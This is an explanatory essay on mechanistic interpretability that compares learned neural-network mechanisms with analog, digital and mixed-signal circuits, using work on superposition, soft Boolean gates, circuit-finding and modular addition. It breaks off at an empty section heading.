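# Are the mechanisms neural networks learn more like analog circuits or digital logic?

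## Analog, digital and mixed-signal circuits, and the parts of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training, rather than rules written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from those numbers how a trained network produces its outputs. Researchers call the mechanisms they find "circuits" and describe some of them using the AND, OR and NOT operations of digital logic. But the quantities inside a network vary smoothly and interfere with one another, as signals do in analog circuits.

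Describing a learned mechanism as digital logic, an analog circuit or a mixture of the two leads to different predictions, although the choice is partly one of words. If someone changes a value inside the network by five per cent, nothing later on should change if the mechanism is logical, whereas the output should shift by a corresponding amount if it is arithmetic. No organised school of researchers defends an "analog view" under that name. The arguments for it appear in papers on other topics, and applying an engineer's terms to those papers is often an interpretation that their authors did not make.

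### The electronic terms

An analog circuit takes in and puts out a continuous range of voltages. A digital circuit restricts its voltages to separate ranges, and engineers give each range a meaning, usually 0 or 1. These definitions come from *From Zero to One*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Harris and Harris (2015), who also point out that digital circuits are a subset of analog ones. Every wire on a digital chip carries a voltage, such as 0.31 or 3.97, and the 0s and 1s are a way of grouping those voltages. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), undergraduate course notes, likewise says that "the world is not inherently digital" and that engineers have to make it behave that way.

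Quantization maps each value in a continuous range to one of a finite number of discrete levels. N bits give 2^N levels, so two bits give four, for instance 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 volt. A signal of 0.4 volts is then recorded as 1/3 volt, and the difference of about 0.07 volts is lost. In theory a continuous signal carries unlimited information, but in practice noise and measurement error hide the finer differences. Harris and Harris put the actual information content of most continuous signals at 10 to 16 bits, or about 1,000 to 65,000 distinguishable levels.

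Quantizing to two levels requires a threshold, the value at which the response changes from one state to the other. A 5-volt system could use a single threshold, counting anything below 2.5 volts as 0 and anything above it as 1. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, this is impractical because telling 2.499 volts from 2.501 takes slow and expensive parts. A better scheme has two thresholds. An input at or below V_IL counts as low, an input at or above V_IH counts as high, and between them is a forbidden zone in which the circuit may do anything.

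One weakness remains. A circuit that sends a 0 at exactly V_IL leaves no room for disturbance, since the slightest noise on the wire pushes the signal into the forbidden zone. So engineers hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs. A circuit must send its 0 at or below V_OL, which is lower than V_IL, and its 1 at or above V_OH, which is higher than V_IH. The gaps are the noise margins. They measure how far a signal can be disturbed before the next stage may read it as a different value:

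NM_high = V_OH − V_IH

NM_low = V_IL − V_OL

Transistor-transistor logic (TTL), one of the main families of logic chips from the 1970s to the 1990s, runs on 5 volts and guarantees outputs of at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. Its inputs accept anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2.0 volts as a 1. The high margin is therefore 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 volts and the low margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 volts, matching the figures in Shelton's (2015) lecture notes for Purdue University. CMOS, a rival family that also runs on 5 volts, has larger margins than TTL, but its high margin is smaller than its low margin.

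| Logic family | V_OL | V_IL | V_IH | V_OH | NM_low | NM_high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL, 5 volts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CMOS, 5 volts | 0.33 | 1.35 | 3.15 | 3.84 | 1.02 | 0.69 |

The CMOS circuit in Harris and Harris can barely tolerate one volt of noise on a 0, and it cannot tolerate that much on a 1. The noise could lower a 1 from 3.84 volts to 2.84, which falls in the forbidden zone.

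A circuit needs gain to provide margins of this kind. Gain is the change in a circuit's output divided by the change in its input. Under the TTL levels, a buffer, which is a gate that passes on the bit it receives, must output at most 0.4 volts for an input of 0.8 volts and at least 2.4 volts for an input of 2.0 volts. The output therefore rises by at least 2.0 volts while the input rises by 1.2, so the average gain across the forbidden zone is at least about 1.7. Outside the zone, the curve of output against input must flatten, because every input from 0 to 0.8 volts has to produce an output between 0 and 0.4. No linear component has a curve like that. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that logic cannot be built from resistors, capacitors and inductors alone, and that it requires nonlinear devices with a gain above 1.

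The flat stretches push a disturbed signal back to the nearest discrete level, which is called level restoration. If a gate sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and noise on the wire raises it to 0.7 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 0 and outputs 0.4 volts or less. This removes the disturbance, so the following wire starts with its full margin. An analog stage cannot do this because 0.7 volts is also a valid analog value, so errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

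Restoration lets engineers talk about 0s and 1s and ignore the voltages. Every gate must turn valid inputs into valid outputs, a rule called the static discipline, so the description is as accurate after a million gates as after one. Without restoration, the labels "0" and "1" would fit the first few stages and then gradually stop fitting. But when a disturbance much larger than the margin pushes a signal into the other range, the next gate restores it to the wrong level, where it looks exactly like a correct bit.

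Many chips combine analog and digital circuitry. *Mixed-signal*, a glossary entry by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, defines these as mixed-signal chips. The part that joins the two kinds of circuit is often a comparator, which compares two voltages and indicates which is larger. One common kind of analog-to-digital converter uses a comparator to run a binary search. To turn 0.4 volts into three bits on a scale from 0 to 1, it first compares the input with 0.5 (below, so 0), then with 0.25 (above, so 1), then with 0.375 (above, so 1). The result is 011, or three eighths. The converter outputs a clean 0 or 1 for each bit even when that bit is wrong. *Mixed-signal Integrated Circuits*, a topic page by the engineering society IEEE, notes that small flaws in the comparator directly limit the converter's accuracy.

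Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) compared the resources that analog and digital computation need. It proposed that a hybrid of the two, spread over many wires, uses resources most efficiently, and that the brain probably works this way. The argument is about energy and wiring in physical systems, so it is only suggestive for trained networks.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts), adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function in wide use is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

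ReLU's input-output curve resembles half of a logic gate's. It is flat below zero, so small disturbances there disappear, but its slope above zero is exactly 1, so disturbances to positive values pass through unchanged. Two ReLUs together can supply the missing half. For example, 4·ReLU(x − 0.375) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.625) is 0 for every x below 0.375 and 1 for every x above 0.625, with a gain of 4 in between. Networks therefore have the parts for level restoration, though whether training combines them this way is an empirical question.

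Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the work of one layer as a sum:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

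Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head (a layer has several) computes a query, a key and a value for every token, matches queries against keys to get positive proportions that add up to 1, and adds the values in those proportions. If one proportion is close to 1, the head effectively selects a single token; otherwise it blends several. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream h by one matrix of weights, applies the nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix: W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Many recent models, including Meta's Llama 3, replace the plain ReLU with a "gated" variant. This kind of gate multiplies one real number by another and is unrelated to logic gates.

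Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far (ignoring a rescaling step that most descriptions omit). Addition does not round or reset values, so an error that layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a later component cancels it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Researchers usually find features as directions in the space of activations, which are the values the network computes for a given input. In this view, the activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a real number that gives the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues describe this view as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that span several dimensions.

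*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting neuron in an image classifier that responded to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs, instead of keeping a neuron for cars. The paper calls this superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but in superposition a network represents more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly.

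Two years later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed it happening in a network small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial features that were each usually 0 and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. They trained the network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. With a ReLU at the output and features that were rarely active, the network represented more, such as five features in two dimensions.

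When feature directions overlap, each active feature adds an unwanted signal, called interference, to the readings of the others. If all directions have length 1, the strength that a later neuron reads for a feature is the feature's true strength plus, for every other active feature, that feature's strength times the overlap. For example, if five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and only one feature is active, at strength 1, then its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the two features on the far side each read −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings, leaving only the correct feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69.

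When two features 144 degrees apart are both active, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias reduces to zero. The feature between them is absent but has a reading of 0.62, which is still 0.31 after the bias, so the output is wrong for all three features. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. If features are rarely active, such collisions are also rare, and the network can tolerate them.

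Elhage and colleagues call interference a kind of noise. An engineer would probably class it with the coupling between neighbouring wires, because it depends on what the other features are doing and is the same whenever the input is the same. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but that such neurons can also arise without it.

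Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training the standard version minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The penalty pushes every strength below its proper value, so the autoencoder is less reliable about how strong a feature is than about whether it is present. A later variant, the JumpReLU autoencoder, gives each feature its own threshold, sets strengths below it to 0, and leaves strengths above it unchanged. Each feature in such a dictionary therefore has both an on/off state and a strength. Listing only the features that are "on" discards their strengths, which the network may or may not use.

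In interpretability, Olah and colleagues define a "circuit" as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weights that connect them. The word does not imply electronics. Later authors also allow whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. Olah and colleagues took the idea of a "circuit motif", a recurring pattern in such graphs, from systems biology. They reported circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features, but a mechanism that only performs weighted addition would also fit the definition.

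### Three questions and three readings

People who ask whether neural networks are analog or digital may mean any of three questions, and the answers are independent.

The hardware that runs most neural networks is digital. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, recalls that by 1989 researchers were already treating neural networks as programs for general-purpose computers, while a separate tradition built special low-power chips modelled on the senses of living creatures. The first approach became commercially dominant, and its networks run on digital processors that store each weight and activation as a number of finite precision. But this is little evidence about whether the mechanisms they learn are digital. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, about as many levels as the best continuous signals that Harris and Harris describe. If finite precision made a quantity digital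 in any interesting sense, most analog voltages would be digital too. Nor does running on continuous quantities make a mechanism analog, since digital logic itself runs on continuous voltages.

A separate question is whether the quantity a network represents is discrete or continuous. A feature for "the text is in French" might represent a yes or no, so that its exact strength doesn't affect later computation. A feature for how positive a film review is might affect later computation at every strength. Both features would be stored as decimals, so telling them apart requires testing whether later computation responds to differences in those values.

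The operation may be logic or arithmetic, whether the values are discrete or continuous. A neuron that counts how many of three on/off features are present performs addition on discrete values and outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3. A comparator takes continuous voltages and returns a yes or a no.

These distinctions give three ways to describe a mechanism. In the Boolean reading, it consists of features that are on or off, combined by logic gates. In the continuous reading, it is arithmetic on real-valued quantities whose exact size matters. The mixed-signal reading combines continuous arithmetic with steps that turn values into discrete ones, so it relies most on the concepts of thresholds, gain and noise margins. Each reading applies to a single mechanism, not a whole network, so one model could contain examples of all three.

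## The case for Boolean gates

In the Boolean view, features are either on or off, and logic gates combine them. If both claims are true, a researcher can replace a grid of weights with a short formula and check it for every combination of inputs.

Some of the first examples came from InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Olah and colleagues traced how its dog-head detectors get their inputs. Over three layers, one chain of neurons detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored chain detects heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both, so these later neurons compute "left OR right" and fire for a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues add that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit some properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The network's car detector, which responds to windows above wheels,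 looks like an AND.

These labels leave out part of what the weights do. In the dog circuit, the excitatory regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so both snouts converge on the same point in the image. The same network's curve detectors also give graded responses, firing strongly for clean curves at the right angle and moderately for imperfect or slightly rotated ones.

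### How a neuron computes AND

A single neuron can compute AND. With two inputs x and y, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, its output is ReLU(x + y − 1). If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If only one is 1, the sum is 0, and if both are 0, the ReLU turns −1 into 0. "Not x" is 1 − x. "x or y" means the same as "not (not x and not y)", so OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). AND and NOT together can express every Boolean function, so a large enough ReLU network can implement any logic circuit.

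Inside a network, x and y are real numbers, and the same formulas then return intermediate values:

| x | y | AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, the AND gate returns 0.5. The inputs fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.3, and the output falls short by their sum. If two such gates feed a third, it receives 0.5 twice and returns 0, so four inputs that all represent "true" produce "false". In an engineer's terms, each gate restores levels at only one end of its range. The AND gate removes small disturbances when both inputs are low, but it passes an input of 0.2 through unchanged when the other input is 1. The OR formula restores high values but lets low ones add up.

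### Gates that share neurons

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes feature channel coding, a way for a network to compute many gates on the same neurons. Each feature a layer computes has a code, which is a set of neurons in that layer. If the code for "x3 and x6" is neurons 4 and 10, then x3 and x6 both have positive weights to both neurons, and each neuron computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The next layer detects the feature by adding up the outputs of the neurons in its code. Codes for different features may share a neuron or two, but each shared neuron matters less when a feature is spread over more neurons.

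This arrangement is visible in the weights. If the weights are laid out as a grid, with a column for each input and a row for each neuron, two inputs to the same AND have positive entries in the same rows. A researcher can look for such patterns of positive and negative weights without running the network.

Earlier work had built codes of this kind by hand, but it was unclear whether ordinary training would produce them. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons between them. The target formula had eight pairs of inputs and was true if both inputs in at least one pair were on. The trained network had a code for each pair. The paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 shared neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 took part in four ANDs, so it would have looked meaningless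 if examined alone.

Sharing neurons between codes can cause false alarms. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, so turning both inputs on produces some evidence for "true". The output stays correct partly because this evidence comes from only two neurons, whereas a real pair such as 3 and 11 activates six. It also stays correct because some neurons, called "negative witnesses", have a negative weight to the output. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it fires when both are on and pushes the output towards "false". Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it responds only weakly to that pair. Adler and colleagues describe these neurons as essentially computing an XOR, because they respond when one member of a pair is on without the other.

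The researchers then tried to recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. For each input, they found the other input whose weights correlated most closely with its own in absolute value. When the network had seen enough training data to learn its task, this procedure almost always recovered every pair. It works because the two inputs in a pair have weights of similar size at every neuron. Their signs match on the positive witnesses and are opposite on the negative ones, so the signs show what each neuron does, but this method ignores them.

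They repeated the analysis with ANDs of four inputs and compared the trained weights with random ones. In networks with 64 hidden neurons and four such ANDs to learn, each AND had about 14 positive witnesses on which all four weights were positive. Chance would produce about two if half the neurons were positive witnesses and each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative. The networks began to make errors on the training data once the formula had about as many ANDs as the network had hidden neurons.

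They also trained a network on an AND of eight ORs, expecting it to compute the ORs first. Instead, it learned the equivalent "not (any pair has both inputs off)", which again consists of ANDs followed by an OR. Because the weights showed a different formula from the one that generated the training data, this result is hard to explain as researchers finding only what they had put in.

Adler and colleagues count two cases as completely decoded. The first is the set of networks trained on ORs of ANDs without negation. The second is a network trained on a simple pattern-matching task, in which it had to report whether a row of 128 zeros and ones contained four consecutive ones. This network was not given a formula, but it learned a code for each position where the four ones could start, with about 13 neurons per code. All of these neurons had a negative bias, as an AND gate should.

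To test how much these codes explain, the researchers wrote a program that reads the hidden neurons and reports which codes are active. The program had a false-positive rate of 6.8 per cent and a false-negative rate of 7.7 per cent, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 per cent for the network itself. It also named exactly the right set of positions for 83 per cent of inputs, which the network had never been trained to do. The codes therefore account for most of the network's behaviour. The program ignores the negative witnesses, which probably explains part of its higher error rates. It isn't purely logical, because it decides whether a code is active by comparing each neuron's real-valued output with a threshold calculated from the weights.

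The sizes of the weights also mattered when one hidden layer served two output formulas. Many neurons had positive weights to both outputs, so the signs alone did not show which formula a neuron was coding for. The researchers had to check which weight was larger.

Adler and colleagues call their finding "soft Boolean logic". The inputs are real numbers, and the gate is ReLU(x + y − b), where b is learned during training. They hypothesise that soft Boolean formulas are central to many complex computations in neural networks, though they say these "do not account for all neural computation". They speculate that the same may be true of biological neurons, after some initial layers that translate analog data into soft Boolean form.

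The experiments support a narrower claim, because nearly all of them used a single hidden layer, and every task had inputs of 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no answer. On such tasks, training was unlikely to produce anything except logic. A single hidden layer also has no long chain of gates along which shortfalls could accumulate. The output passes through a sigmoid, which flattens towards 0 and 1. In one example, switching on an input that should have been off changed the output from 0.9999 to 0.0015. A network with many layers would have to keep its values usable without a sigmoid after each gate.

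### Signs and sizes in larger image classifiers

If features are either on or off, a network should work almost as well without the exact sizes of its activations. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *The Sign Code*. They split each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude.

In their first experiment, they kept only the signs in the last hidden layer, not the magnitudes, and labelled each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar signs. This classifier's error rate came within 3 percentage points of the full network's when the network was wide and deep, but the gap was substantial for narrow or shallow networks.

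In their second experiment, they altered the networks directly. Flipping 20 per cent of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes. Keeping the signs but replacing every magnitude with a random number left a ResNet-18, an image classifier with shortcut connections around its layers, with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy on small photographs. Networks without shortcuts were less robust. On images of house numbers, they lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU or its smooth relatives GELU and SiLU, and about 2 points with tanh, a function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically.

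Göring and colleagues attribute the pattern to averaging. Each neuron's sign acts as a vote for or against a class. If the votes lean consistently one way, their total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, d, while the variation due to magnitudes grows at most as √d. Quadrupling the width of a layer therefore doubles the vote total relative to that variation.

This strongly supports the first claim of the Boolean reading, but the random-magnitude result depends on an extra step. After replacing the magnitudes, the researchers reset every later neuron to its sign from the undisturbed run. Otherwise, random magnitudes in one layer would have flipped signs in the next, because each sign comes from a weighted sum of real numbers. So a ResNet can classify without correct magnitudes if it is given the correct signs, but it may still need the magnitudes to compute those signs. The experiments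 also provide little evidence about the second claim, since adding up votes is arithmetic even when each vote is binary. Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Logical formulas for whole language models

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, looked for logic in the behaviour of whole models, including language models with up to 14 billion weights. They chose ten words or phrases in a prompt and masked them in every combination, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 versions. They fitted the model's output with a sum of AND and OR terms. An AND term adds a fixed number to the output if all its words are visible, and an OR term adds its number if at least one is.

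*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. In "I am a green hand means that I am a", the words "green" and "hand" together push the model towards "beginner", and masking either word removes the effect. With v for the model's score for "beginner" when all other words are masked, the size of this AND term is:

v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither word)

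Suppose the four scores are 5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The AND term is then 5 − 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. If the two words' effects simply added, the score with both visible would be 2 and the term would be 0. The term measures how far the words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

With enough terms, such a formula can reproduce any list of 1,024 outputs exactly, so a close match is informative only if it takes few terms. Zhang and colleagues found only about 10 to 79 terms of noticeable size per input, depending on the model, out of roughly 2,000 candidates. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pairs of language models from different developers also shared many of the same terms.

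A short list of terms is still weak evidence for logic. The method counts a single word's effect as an AND with one input, so a model that only added up the effects of ten words would also have a short list, with ten terms and a constant. The terms also have real-valued sizes, and the formula sums them. Masking makes each word fully present or fully absent, and on inputs of 0 and 1, the gate ReLU(x + y − 1) gives the same answers as multiplication, x·y. The two differ only for values in between. For 0.8 and 0.7, multiplication gives 0.56 and the gate gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the terms to the whole network, so their work does not identify any component that acts as a gate.

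### Finding gates between components

Researchers locate gates inside a model by replacing individual activations and observing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. Both use a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour being studied and a "corrupted" prompt that does not. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Denoising does the reverse, to see whether a clean activation restores the behaviour on the corrupted prompt.

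Noising and denoising find different parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron acting as an AND gate raises the score of "Prize" only when both words are present. Corrupting either word's signal breaks the completion, so noising finds both inputs. Restoring only one leaves the other corrupted, so denoising finds neither. With an OR gate, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither, because either input is enough to produce the behaviour.

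Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort connections. They added a third gate, the ADDER, whose output is the sum of its inputs. They built a toy version of each gate, with both inputs equal to 1 for the AND and OR gates, and inputs of 1 and 1.5 for the ADDER. Corrupting an input sets it to 0.

| Gate | Output with both inputs clean | Output with one corrupted | Output with both corrupted | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
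|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | yes | yes |

Many search programs corrupt connections one after another and leave the unimportant ones corrupted. Such a program finds only one input of an OR gate, and the order of the search determines which one. Corrupting the first input doesn't change the output, because the second input is enough to sustain it, so the program discards the first. Corrupting the second as well does change the output, so the program keeps the second. Most existing methods for finding circuits use this kind of corruption, called noising, so Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits found this way have tended to omit parts of OR gates.

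Their own method runs both searches. It labels a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as ADDER if both do. They applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". As a check, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

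The labels also matched earlier findings about this task. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, one attention head that continues earlier patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, such as several heads of one kind that could replace each other.

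Real backups compensate less fully than OR gates would, though. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of "backup" heads, which become active when a researcher disables another head, as OR gates. But they cite a measurement in which the backup made up for only about 70% of the lost effect, whereas a true OR gate would make up for all of it and an ADDER for none.

### The ADDER problem

Chen and colleagues also measured how common each type of gate is and how much it contributes to the output. The shares depend heavily on the search method. A method that keeps every connection above a fixed cut-off found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A second, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients (how the output responds to very small changes), found far fewer OR connections. A third, which learns which connections to keep, found mostly ADDER connections and few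 AND or OR connections, partly because it evaluates each connection separately. If an AND gate with two inputs has an effect of 0.8, each input is credited with only 0.4 and is more likely to be dropped.

The shares also depend on how many connections each search returns. If noising returns many more than denoising, the method mislabels some ADDER connections as AND, and if it returns many fewer, the method mislabels some as OR. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits about the same size. But if they are exactly the same size, the number of connections found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. AND and OR would then appear equally common in any network, so these figures cannot be used to measure how common each gate is.

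The contributions were more consistent. Across the three tasks and all three search methods, replacing an ADDER changed the output more than replacing an AND or OR gate, and AND and OR gates had similar effects. Chen and colleagues call ADDERs the primary framework of the circuit. This is a problem for the Boolean reading, because an ADDER is not a logic gate. Its output depends on how much each input contributes, and its definition includes no rounding.

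A defender of the Boolean reading could reply that addition is compatible with logic if every input is on or off and counts equally. The sum is then a whole number, and digital chips add whole numbers using AND, OR and XOR gates. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team on making language models forget harmful knowledge, takes this view and defines an ADDER's state as the number of its active inputs. But this assumes that the inputs are equal. The inputs to the toy ADDER were 1 and 1.5, and the method that labels a connection ADDER doesn't check whether its contribution comes in fixed steps.

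A sum becomes a gate once something applies a threshold to it. The AND gate ReLU(x + y − 1) is itself a sum followed by a threshold. If whatever reads the toy ADDER responds only to totals above 2, the two together compute AND. With a threshold of 0.5 they compute OR, and with a threshold of 1.2 the result depends only on the larger input.

*CLUE* uses this idea to turn circuits into Boolean formulas. To preserve a skill, the method treats an ADDER as an AND, since losing any input would weaken the skill. To remove harmful knowledge, it treats an ADDER as an OR, since any remaining input would preserve some of that knowledge. A standard logic solver then identifies which parts of the model to retrain. On two language models with 7 billion weights each, this removed the unwanted knowledge more effectively and preserved other abilities better than earlier methods of choosing what to retrain.

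The logical description is useful for editing models, but the threshold in *CLUE* comes from the researchers' goal. The same ADDER becomes an AND or an OR depending on whether they want to keep a skill or delete it. For the Boolean reading to describe the mechanism itself, a later part of the network would have to apply the threshold, and changes that do not cross it would have to leave the output unchanged. Noising and denoising cannot show whether this happens when they switch each connection fully between its clean and corrupted values. Halving one input would be more informative. In the toy circuits, this leaves the OR gate at 1 but lowers the AND gate from 1 to 0.5, so even a connection that the method correctly labels AND may carry a quantity whose exact size matters.

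## The case for continuous computation

The strongest evidence for continuous computation comes from modular addition, the toy task whose learned mechanism researchers understand best. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. Small networks trained on this task turn each number into an angle and add the angles, even though the inputs and answers are discrete and logic gates could compute the answer.

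### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the mechanism in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. After training on 30 per cent of the pairs, the network added nearly all the others correctly.

The method can be pictured with the numbers 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 90 is at 286.7 degrees. Their angles add up to 446 degrees, which is a full turn plus 86 degrees, the position of 27. Dropping the full turn is the same as subtracting 113, so the result matches ordinary arithmetic, where 50 + 90 = 140 and 140 − 113 = 27.

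The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It also uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the numbers 0 to 112 wind around k times, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. To add two angles, the network needs the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

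The attention heads and the MLP compute these values. The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Several experiments support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores. It fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five, so what they removed was mostly noise.

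Two of their other tests bear on whether the parts act as switches. In one, they replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with smooth formulas, each a quadratic in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change, which would be surprising if the neurons worked by turning sharply on and off. In the other, the attention heads' proportions varied smoothly with the inputs, and replacing the S-shaped function that sets them with a straight line reduced the loss by about 12 per cent. The heads were therefore working as nearly linear multipliers, although they could have acted as selectors.

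The mechanism also formed gradually. The network's accuracy on new pairs jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data, long after it had memorised the training pairs, a delay researchers call "grokking". But the five waves had been growing since about pass 1,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed poor. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers under a training penalty on large weights. Grokking therefore shows that a sudden change in behaviour can come from parts that change smoothly. According to Barez and colleagues, it is also the setting in which researchers have tracked a mechanism's formation most completely.

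### Why one frequency is not enough

A cosine is almost flat near its peak, so one frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong one. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. A disturbance the size of that 0.0015 gap could change the answer.

A higher frequency lowers the neighbour's score but raises that of another wrong answer. With k = 14, the neighbour scores 0.71, but the answer 8 places away scores 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. Since 113 is prime, every frequency gives some wrong answer this same high score.

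Nanda and colleagues explain that adding several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that scores well on one tends to score badly on another. The table gives the scores for larger and larger sets of the network's frequencies, with all frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

| Frequencies | Score of right answer | Score of best wrong answer | Its distance from the right answer | Gap |
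|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.47 | 48 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 4 | 2.90 | 39 | 1.10 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 16 | 2.41 |

With all five, the gap is about 1,600 times as large as with one, and the immediate neighbour scores −1.97.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

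m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2. Six random frequencies therefore have at least a 90 per cent chance of producing a gap above 0.6. The required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks followed the same pattern.

The wide gap also limits what the example proves. Making one of the five waves 5 per cent stronger would change the scores by up to 0.05, but the answer would stay the same because it depends only on which score is highest.

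### Three explanations of the MLP

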